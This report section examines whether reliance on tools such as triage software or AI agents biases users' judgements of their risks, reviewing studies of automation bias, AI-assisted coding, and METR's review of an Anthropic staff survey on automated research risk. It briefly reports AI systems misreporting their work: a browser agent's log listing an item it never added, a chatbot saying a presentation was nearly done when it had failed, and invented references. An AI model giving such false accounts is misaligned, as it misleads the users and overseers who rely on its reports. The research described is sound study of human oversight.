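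If the harm is great enough, a group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial on exactly the same facts. Where q is the chance, before any news arrives, that it will be good, the condition is

(1 − q)(G − B) < d × (−B)

The left side is the pull towards denial that a member would feel if everyone else carried on whatever the news. The right side is the loss that the others' denial inflicts on her. With G at 10, q at 0.8 and the other numbers as before, the left side is 3 and the right side is 4, so the condition holds. If only half of her result depended on the others, the right side would fall to 2.5 and the group would have just one stable outcome. (Even when the condition holds, both outcomes are possible only if members care about hopeful thoughts neither too little nor too much.)

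For a ward, then, it matters who bears the harm from the software's mistakes. If the mistakes lead to lawsuits or a closed department, everyone who works there loses through the others' optimism (B is negative), and denial could spread. If patients bear the harm and nobody traces it to the ward, the staff lose little through each other's optimism, so denial would spread less by this route. Patients would not necessarily be safer, because the staff would also have less reason of their own to stop relying on the software.

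Bénabou draws two further conclusions relevant to incident reviews. Subordinates tend to follow a leader into realism or denial, because managers' decisions usually affect their staff more than staff decisions affect managers. Worse news can make a loosely connected group accept the facts, but when people's fortunes are closely tied together, it can push a group that was facing the facts into denial.

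In the model, collective denial can arise among people who are each doing the best they can for themselves, without anyone copying anyone else, but the model is not evidence of how often this happens. Bénabou noted that no formal study had yet examined motivated thinking across a whole firm, and drew on official inquiries and histories of financial crises. He also cites Cheng and colleagues, who compared people working in mortgage finance with property lawyers and financial analysts from other fields. The mortgage managers bought homes more often when prices were at their highest, and were slower to sell once prices began to fall. They were spending their own money, so they can't just have been telling their employers what the employers wanted to hear. But people who already believed in property may have been drawn to mortgage finance.

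### Not wanting to look

Both models assume that people can steer their own beliefs. An easy way to do this is defensive information avoidance, or avoiding useful information because it might be unwelcome. Bénabou describes two sets of experiments in which people received several rounds of feedback on how they ranked in an IQ test. They gave bad news less weight than probability theory requires, and many paid to avoid learning their exact score. Both effects disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so participants weren't simply bad at handling numbers. Investors similarly check their portfolios online much more often on days when the market is up.

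Shepherd and Kay tested whether depending on a system makes people avoid information about it. In early 2011, as the United States was recovering from recession, they gave 197 adults either a simple or a complicated account of the economy and asked which newspaper articles they would like to read. Among the people most affected by the recession, those who read the complicated account were less interested than those who read the simple one in articles whose headlines were gloomy or didn't show whether the news was good or bad. They were no less interested in articles with cheerful headlines. Among people the recession had hardly affected, the complicated account increased interest in the gloomy articles. In a separate study of 163 Americans, people who found energy policy confusing were more likely to say they would rather not know about an oil shortage, but only if they had read that the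 oil would last 40 years rather than 240.

Boredom with a difficult subject doesn't easily explain this pattern, since bored readers should skip the cheerful articles too. But feeling dependent may not be the cause. In the final study, 58 Canadians read either the complicated account or the simple one. Those who read the complicated one felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more and wanted to hear less about the economy. This fits the order of events the theory predicts, but a sample of 58 can do little to rule out other orders.

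People who felt the recession most were generally keener to read about it, and only the complicated account removed that keenness. Similarly, dependence on the software could lead nurses to follow its errors closely if they understand roughly how it ranks patients, but they may prefer not to open the monthly error report if they don't. *A Model of Defensive Information Avoidance in Information Systems Use* (Neben, 2015) proposed a theory of how users of computer systems avoid unwelcome information and ways to test it by measuring bodily and brain responses, but reported no results.

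### Does it take a motive at all?

A nurse might also underrate the software's risks without meaning to. People tend to see useful technologies as less risky, although many useful things, such as surgery and cars, are dangerous. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), the psychologist Melissa Finucane and colleagues proposed that people often base their judgements of both a thing's usefulness and its risk on a general good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

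To test the theory, they gave people information about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Some participants read that the technology's benefits were high or that they were low, with no mention of its risks. Others read only about its risks. People who had learned that a technology was very beneficial tended to rate it as less risky, and people who had learned that its risks were low tended to rate it as more beneficial. In another experiment, the inverse relationship between ratings of risk and benefit was stronger when participants had to answer quickly. That fits the theory, because feelings come faster than analysis.

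None of these people had anything to lose if food preservatives turned out to be dangerous, so the effect doesn't require wanting a particular answer. It might not require a feeling either. A participant could reason that society wouldn't rely so heavily on a technology if it were very dangerous. That is a fair guess for someone with no other information, but a bad one for someone who can check the incident record. For example, saving a hospital ward an hour a night doesn't make software miss fewer infections.

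The nurse sees the software's benefits on every shift and its failures only occasionally, so she could rate it as safer than it is even if she wouldn't mind losing it. On a real ward, the people who benefit most from a tool are usually also those who depend on it most, so comparing heavy users with light users can't separate the affect heuristic from motivated reasoning. Telling half of the nurses that their unit will soon switch products would help. If their ratings stayed the same, the affect heuristic would be the better explanation.

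A reviewer with no stake in the software could still underrate its risks after an hour's presentation on the time it saves. The affect heuristic can also have the opposite effect. After a shocking incident, staff who feel bad about the software may overrate its dangers and forget what it does well.

### From governments to triage software

Nearly all participants in the dependence experiments judged a government, a university or some other authority. They said whether they trusted it, supported its decisions or thought it legitimate, but none estimated how often it would injure someone. A person can think an institution is legitimate and still expect it to make mistakes. Shepherd and Kay came closest to asking for a safety rating when they asked whether participants trusted officials to deal with a technology's faults, but the answers were still judgements of the officials.

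The dependence was also much weaker than a nurse's after two years on a ward that can no longer manage without its software. Participants only read a paragraph about how much their country matters to them. Real dependence might have a much larger effect, but it also brings knowledge. A citizen hardly ever sees an energy ministry at work, whereas a nurse sees the software rank dozens of patients in a shift and finds out what was wrong with many of them. Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it, and a nurse who has seen the software fail repeatedly will struggle to justify calling it safe. Her dependence is more likely to affect her answers where she has little evidence, such as how the software would handle a rare disease or what happened to the patients it sent home.

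There is some evidence that having a stake in an outcome can distort a factual estimate. Bénabou cites an experiment by Guy Mayraz, who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them to predict that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they would gain from a high or low price. The participants had not chosen their roles, so neither self-selection nor loyalty to a past decision can explain the difference. But they were forecasting a price, and did not have the kind of working knowledge a nurse has.

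The effect sizes from these studies therefore can't be applied to a hospital. Dependence probably makes some users judge their tools too leniently, but this evidence doesn't show by how much, or whether the effect would persist after a serious failure. A hospital group could learn more by reducing some wards' dependence on its triage software. It could promise a randomly chosen half of its wards enough temporary nurses to cover triage if it withdrew the software, then ask staff on every ward to assess the same incident file. If staff on the wards with guaranteed cover judged the incident more severely, the other wards' greater dependence would be the likely reason.

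## Can heavy users miss a tool's failures without any motive?

A nurse may also rate the triage software as safer than it is because she never noticed most of its mistakes. This can happen even if she doesn't depend on the software, didn't choose it, and doesn't have the good feeling about it that drives the affect heuristic. Human-factors researchers have described two ways she could miss the mistakes. One is automation complacency, which means checking too little, as when she stops looking over the patients the software has ranked as non-urgent. The other is automation bias, which means following a system's output, or failing to act without its prompt, despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, she may see that a patient is feverish and confused but leave him in the queue because the software put him there.

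### Watching a machine that nearly always works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about seven in eight or just over half. For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

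After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the variable routine caught roughly four-fifths. But when watching the systems was their only task, people did it very well, however reliable the routine was. They were evidently able to see the failures, but were distracted when they also had to handle the steering and the fuel. None of them had chosen the routine or stood to lose it. A triage nurse with a ringing phone and a full waiting room also has several tasks to handle.

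*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a similar experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks, and half of them had an aid that told them when and how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to prompt them in six and gave a wrong instruction in another six. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always right.

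Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of them. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors by obeying an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the other instruments contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall because it was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for students without it. They also underestimated the aid, thinking it had flagged about 81% of events when it had flagged 94%. So people can miss a tool's failures without overrating the tool. But Skitka's team had warned these students that the aid made mistakes, and asked for their estimates after little more than an hour of use. A nurse who has used the software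 for two years without such a warning or any obvious trouble may judge it differently.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied people running a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which participants could usually check by opening two to four instrument readings. In two earlier studies with this simulation, 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis, most of them without opening all the readings needed to check it.

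Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can follow an aid's wrong advice in three ways: they may not look at the contrary information, may look at it and discount it, or may look at it without taking it in. A motivated reviewer also discounts contrary evidence, but these participants had no stake in the aid. So a nurse who gives too little weight to an incident report may simply be used to trusting the software over other sources.

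Experts can also be misled by a tool's wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but this percentage understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate.

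*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Practice alone doesn't cure complacency, training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and teams are susceptible as well as individuals. The hospital therefore can't assume that its most experienced nurses have noticed the software's errors, or that two nurses on a shift will catch errors that one would miss.

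### Checking the work of AI agents

Newer experiments have found similar lapses with AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort. People who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer mistakes, so users who trust a tool from the start may see fewer reasons to change their minds.

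AI agents carry out many-step tasks on their own, which leaves their users with more to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions had warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

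In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the compulsory tests, but often in ways that were unlikely to reveal the fault. In one task, the agent's code totalled a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants ran a check that exposed the fault but did not realise what the result meant.

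People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at fixing the defects than people who seldom did. Programming skill did help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced. The ward's newer nurses have never sorted patients by hand, and they depend on the software most. If triage is similar, they are probably also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

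Users may also rely on the agent's own account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. One participant had it order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster without making them meaningfully more accurate. When people missed an error, those using the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those using the old one. The sizes of these effects are uncertain with so few participants, but because an agent's log can be wrong, incident reviewers also have reason to compare it with what actually happened.

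### How much checking is enough?

In 2000 the engineers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, and if a machine rarely fails, the best policy may be to check it rarely. Even someone who follows the best policy will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the machine fails. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often people ought to check and then show that they check less often.

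A simple version of the calculation compares the cost of a check with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, h the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

e × h × L > c

Suppose 2% of the software's outputs are wrong and a check catches half of the errors. Then e × h is 0.01, so a check is worthwhile only if the harm from an uncaught error would be more than 100 times the burden of checking. A one-minute check is clearly worthwhile if the error could leave a man with a blood infection waiting for four hours. It may not be if the worst result is that someone with a sprained wrist sees a doctor ten minutes too early. A nurse who checks one patient in ten could therefore be checking the right number, provided she picks the patients for whom a check is worthwhile.

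The objection weakens the 1993 experiment, because Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected and did not compare their checking with an optimum. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* later made that comparison for a similar flight simulation. In that model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less well by the model's measure. This suggests some real complacency, if the model weights each kind of mistake correctly. Skitka's commission errors are also harder to excuse, since the students knew the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

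The best rate of checking also depends on which harms from errors are counted. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an AI agent should stop and ask its user to confirm its work so that the whole task takes the least time. In a test with 48 people, stopping at these points cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. But their model counts an error only as time spent finding and redoing work. A hospital that used it for triage would have to add the harm to patients, which would usually call for more checks.

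### How rare checking spoils the record

Even if the nurse checks as often as her daily work justifies, she may check too rarely for anyone to learn how often the software fails. Suppose it produces 10,000 outputs in a year and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. She checks one output in ten at random, so the 1,000 she checks include about 20 of the errors. She catches half of those, so she records about 10 of the 200 errors.

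recorded rate = true rate × share checked × share of errors caught = 2% × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1%

A reviewer who divides the 10 recorded errors by the 10,000 outputs will conclude that the software errs 0.1% of the time, when the true rate is 2%. This can happen even if neither the nurse nor the reviewer wanted a good result. If the reviewer knows that the nurse checked only 1,000 outputs, the estimate rises to 1%, which is still half the true rate because it leaves out the errors she missed in the outputs she checked.

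The table shows how the same software would look with other amounts of checking, if checks always caught half the errors they could.

| Share of outputs checked | Errors among them | Errors recorded | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 100 | 1% |
| Half | 100 | 50 | 0.5% |
| One in ten | 20 | 10 | 0.1% |
| One in fifty | 4 | 2 | 0.02% |

Suppose two wards use the same software, but one checks half of its outputs and the other checks a tenth. The software will seem five times as dangerous in the first ward. If nurses check less as they come to trust the software, the recorded error rate will fall even if the software has not improved, and they may take this as proof that they were right to check less.

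Real records may be less misleading than this. Nurses don't check at random, and if they check most carefully when a patient worries them, they will find more of the errors than this calculation assumes. Some errors are also discovered later, when a patient gets worse in the waiting room. But the agent experiment gives no reason to think that more than half of errors would be caught. Participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects, even though they had just one piece of code to check and, unlike nurses, no waiting room to manage.

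This problem undermines the test of showing nurses and non-users the full record to see whether their ratings converge. If the nurses' own checks produced the record, non-users who read it will be misled too, and both groups may agree on a wrong rating. An experienced user's strong prior can be wrong for the same reason if it rests on such a log.

One remedy is to measure how many errors users miss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them. If the hospital planted 100 errors and the nurse reported 5, it could estimate that she catches about one in twenty, so the 10 real errors she found would suggest a total of about 200. That estimate would be rough. With only 5 of 100 caught, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 11%, which would put the number of real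 errors between about 90 and 600. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones and, on a live ward, involve invented patients.

The hospital could instead have clinicians thoroughly re-examine 500 of the year's outputs, chosen at random. If they found 10 errors, the true error rate would probably be between 1% and 3.6%. A reviewer would learn more from these 500 careful checks than from the nurse's 1,000 quick ones, because careful checks miss fewer errors.

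### After people have seen a failure

Users who do notice an error may judge the tool too harshly. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not. This held even for those who had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to give up on an algorithm after an error one would forgive in a person. A nurse who remembers the man with the blood infection could therefore underrate software that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

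*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a milder response to errors. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents each time it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

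Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the error rate. Participants bid less than this at every error rate, and the gap was largest when the tool had done well. Their bids fell by only 6 cents from the lowest error rate to the highest, although the tool's record justified a fall of 20. They had some reason for caution, because ten attempts are a small sample and they had to write their own instructions for the tool. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have been more forgiving of a person.

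Trainers can use a tool's failures to teach people to check it. In 2008 the psychologists Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees on the life-support simulation experience failures of the diagnostic aid during practice. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. Manzey and colleagues also found that failures changed people's behaviour more than good experiences did.

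The benefit may be narrow, however. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms in training, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later watched more carefully for missed alarms and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and were just as likely to act on a wrong one. A hospital that wants its nurses to question wrong rankings should probably include wrong rankings in their training, as well as software outages.

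The benefit may also be brief. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If nurses behave the same way, they will catch more errors in the days after the infection case than a month later, and the software will appear from the ward's log to have got worse and then recovered.

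## How well do people judge the AI systems they work with?

Many participants in the complacency experiments were new to the tool they were supervising. The ward's nurses have used theirs daily for two years, which might have corrected any wrong ideas they started with. Software developers are a good group for testing this, because many of them work with AI all day and researchers can time their work.

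### Do people know how much time AI saves them?

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers had expected AI to speed them up. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (later update, METR, 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

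These skilled developers were judging work they had just done on their own projects, and they were wrong even about whether AI had helped or hindered them. The figure is out of date because the trial used tools from the first half of 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original ten took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

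METR thinks the real gains were larger, because the trial was losing the people who valued AI most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. A growing share refused to do half their work without it for $50 an hour, though the lower pay probably put some people off too, since the first trial had paid $150. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

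The kind of dependence described in this report's ward example is hard to study. If the hospital asked nurses to volunteer for a month without the triage software, those who would miss it most would probably not volunteer, so the results would cover only nurses who depend on it less.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments on simpler work, with 2,691 people and 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, while others were randomly assigned to do the tasks with or without one.

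| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People accurately predicted how long they would need on their own. Nearly all of the error was in their predictions of how long they would need with AI, because writing the request and reading the answer took longer than they expected. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower.

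Participants also overestimated how much effort the tasks would take without AI. They estimated 2.66 on a seven-point scale, while people who did the tasks without AI reported 2.36. If the nurses make the same mistake about triage, they will fear losing the software more than they should. But none of these tasks took more than a few minutes, and a nurse who has never sorted patients by hand may be right to dread it.

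Yu and colleagues then tested whether experience corrects the error. They had people do two tasks, either with AI or alone, and afterwards let everyone choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it on 44.5% of the later tasks, while those who had started alone chose it on 27.7%. The group that started with AI had also become more inclined to think AI was faster. This may be because people mistake ease for speed. In the timing experiment, those using AI reported clearly less effort than those working alone but finished only slightly sooner. Two short tasks give people little experience, though, and years of use might teach them more.

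### Why a mistake about benefit is not a mistake about risk

None of these findings shows that users underestimate risk. A developer could overestimate the time AI saves her and still know exactly how often its code fails. The two judgements also draw on different evidence, since she is there for all the time she spends working with the tool but may never hear about a fault that someone else encounters months later.

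A mistake about benefit can still lead to the wrong decision about safety. Suppose the nurses correctly judge that the triage software's errors do as much harm as losing 30 minutes of nursing time on each shift, but they believe the software saves 60 minutes when it saves 10.

net value the nurses believe in = 60 − 30 = 30 minutes gained

real net value = 10 − 30 = 20 minutes lost

Hospital staff could estimate the software's risk correctly and still be wrong to call it safe enough to keep, if they overestimated how much time it saved. A reviewer who checked only their risk estimate would miss this error, so the hospital would also need to time the work.

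People who overestimate a system's benefit may also rate its risk lower. In the affect-heuristic experiments, people who learned that a technology was very useful tended to rate it as less dangerous. Yu and colleagues didn't ask about danger, so we don't know whether their participants' enthusiasm had this effect.

### What heavy users think of AI

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, found that frequent AI users were less likely to believe that using AI undermines independent thinking. Using AI may have reassured them, or people without that worry may use it more. Some may also have watched their own thinking and noticed no harm. A survey taken at a single point in time can't separate these explanations.

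In the same project, readers scored the reasoning in two texts on one topic, one by a person and one by an AI. Nobody told them which was which, but about nine in ten guessed correctly. Readers who scored the AI's text higher praised its evidence and the studies it cited, although the AI had invented the references. Cun and colleagues conclude that opinions about AI influenced the scores. But there was only one pair of texts, so some readers may have preferred the AI's text and then found reasons, whatever they thought of AI in general.

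People who use AI heavily can still be sceptical of it. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Most were very sceptical about what AI would do to society. Some also worried about its effect on their own minds, including a man who had caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. These concerns did not make them plan to use it less.

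Even serious failures did not always stop people from using a chatbot. A business owner asked one to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, she found it had failed and had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had improved her life in other ways. A medical student said of his chatbot, "It isn't supposed to be reliable," after it had given him an invented figure in answer to a question about investing.

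These people would probably give AI a fairly high risk rating in a questionnaire, yet they depend on it and forgive its mistakes. So a user may estimate the danger realistically and still be lenient about how much of it she tolerates. On the ward, it would help to ask the nurses separately how often they think the software endangers a patient and how often it would have to do so before they wanted it removed. The sample of 51 is small, and the researchers recruited people who had already built AI into their lives, so the study missed anyone who had stopped using it after a failure. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which sells a chatbot.

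Heavy use also doesn't always indicate dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after an experiment on emotional support from chatbots. In the experiment, 89 people talked to an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 carried on as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot and more satisfied with it, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence. A year later, what people used AI for was more informative than how often they used it. Those who used it to manage their feelings were more likely to have trouble controlling their use. Emotional support differs greatly from triage, but the finding is a reason to be wary of using log-in counts to decide who on the ward depends on the software.

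### Misreading safety figures

An experiment in Germany came closer to an incident review because it asked people to read safety data. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) showed adults small tables of invented test results and asked which of two systems performed better. In one table, conventional cars had completed 223 test drives without a dangerous incident and 75 with one, while self-driving cars had completed 107 without and 21 with. The right answer was the self-driving cars, which had an incident on 16% of their drives, compared with 25% for the conventional cars, even though the conventional cars had more safe drives. Other participants saw the figures swapped between the two types of car, and a control group saw them with the labels "A" and "B".

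Hemesath and Tepe measured participants' attitudes to AI before showing them the tables. In the control group, attitude made no difference. When the labels mentioned AI, people did better if the right answer suited their attitude and worse if it didn't. In a version about parking permits, with 1,692 participants, those whose attitudes strongly matched the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to find it, and those whose attitudes strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. The effect was similar in the version about cars. In a version about predicting which prisoners would reoffend, people did worse when the right answer conflicted with their attitude, but not significantly better when it matched.

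The control group strengthens this design, because if people who like AI were merely better at arithmetic, they would have done better with "A" and "B" as well. The wording leaves some doubt, however, because participants had to say which system they thought was more reliable on the basis of the table. Someone who had read a lot about self-driving cars might have answered partly from that knowledge. Kahan's warning about priors applies here, since such a person could have read the table correctly and still not have believed it.

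The bias also ran in both directions. People who disliked AI misread figures that favoured it, and people who liked AI misread figures that counted against it. Someone who avoids AI because she distrusts it does not rely on a system that the review could take away, but she may still misread the incident file.

### Which studies could show that reliance lowers risk ratings?

None of these studies shows that reliance makes people rate a system as safer. To show that, researchers would have to vary how much people rely on the system and then ask them to judge its dangers from the same evidence, and each study omits at least one of those steps.

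| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| METR, developer trials | Whether AI was allowed on each task | Time taken |
| Yu and colleagues, last experiment | Whether people began with AI or alone | Later choice of AI, beliefs about speed |
| Hemesath and Tepe | Labels and figures in a table | Reading of performance and safety data |
| Cun and colleagues, questionnaire | Nothing about use | Use of AI and opinions of it |
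| Beacock and colleagues | Nothing | Use, experiences and worries |

Yu and colleagues assigned people to use a chatbot but did not ask them about its risk. Even if they had, two short tasks would have created at most a habit, and participants would have lost nothing if the chatbot disappeared. Hemesath and Tepe measured the right kind of outcome but did not try to change people's existing attitudes.

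A hospital group about to introduce triage software could run a better test by drawing lots to decide which wards got it first, which would rule out self-selection. Staff on all the wards would rate the same incident files before the software arrived and again a year later. If ratings became milder on the wards with the software than on the others, using it would be the cause.

Staff who use the software for a year both learn about it and come to depend on it. To separate these effects, the hospital group could promise temporary nurses to half of the wards with software, again chosen by lot, because staff with and without that promise would know the software equally well. The incident files should come from cases where investigators have since established what went wrong. Otherwise the experiment would show which group judged more leniently, but not which group was right.

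An experiment could avoid METR's difficulty by starting with wards that have never had the software, since nobody would have to give anything up. It would still need to be long, because five weeks of daily chatbot use produced no measurable dependence, and the ward took two years to cut half its triage posts.

### Sixteen employees and one question

AI companies already use their own staff's opinions in formal judgements of risk. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report on what might happen if its models could do research by themselves. If AI could take over AI researchers' work, the technology and its dangers might grow dramatically faster. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe arising this way from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, was very low.

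Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so they could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes in detail. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

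Eleven people gave that answer and five gave a different one. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said that it didn't. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. METR wrote a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the statement.

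METR's more serious criticisms were about what the survey could prove, even if all sixteen answers had been clear. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to tick the same box as someone who thought there was a 45% chance. That difference matters a great deal when the claim is that a catastrophe is very unlikely. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

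METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter well, citing its own trial in which developers had misjudged how AI affected their speed. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could foresee the most it might do with better software around it. Anthropic had not made clear how long the sixteen staff had used Opus 4.6 or what access they had, so METR couldn't tell how experienced these operators were.

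The survey's wording may have encouraged staff to answer "no". Its title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line told staff that their answers were a main input to "ruling out or in" that level. The table containing the crucial question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the wording could nudge staff towards understating the model's abilities, though it didn't object to telling people what a survey is for. It counted the wording as a minor problem, along with the small sample.

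METR also treated the follow-up as a minor problem. It worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

Following up on only one kind of answer can distort a result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether the model could replace a researcher. Thirty think it could and 70 don't, but one in ten people in each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The first count is then 27 + 7 = 34 yes answers. The company talks only to those 34 people, and the seven who misread the question correct themselves, which leaves 27. Nobody talks to the three who meant yes but ticked no. The count was four too high and is now three too low, so it is about as accurate as before, but any remaining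 error now favours the company. Contacting everyone, or a random selection, would avoid this.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of the model supported this, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research. An absence of reports means more here than an empty error log does on a ward, because the automation of a whole field would be hard to miss. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. (Anthropic had the power to veto the review's publication, but removed nothing from it.)

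METR also found a gap in the argument. A model might speed up AI research enormously without replacing anyone. The danger Anthropic described could still arise if the model did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about replacing junior researchers would therefore not have settled whether that danger existed.

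### When admiring a tool makes it look more dangerous

Nurses who admire the software and nurses who can't manage without it are both likely to call it safe. Anthropic's question separated admiration from dependence, because the danger was that the model would be too good at its job. An employee who was very impressed by Opus 4.6 would be more inclined to say that it could replace a colleague, and so to rate the risk as higher.

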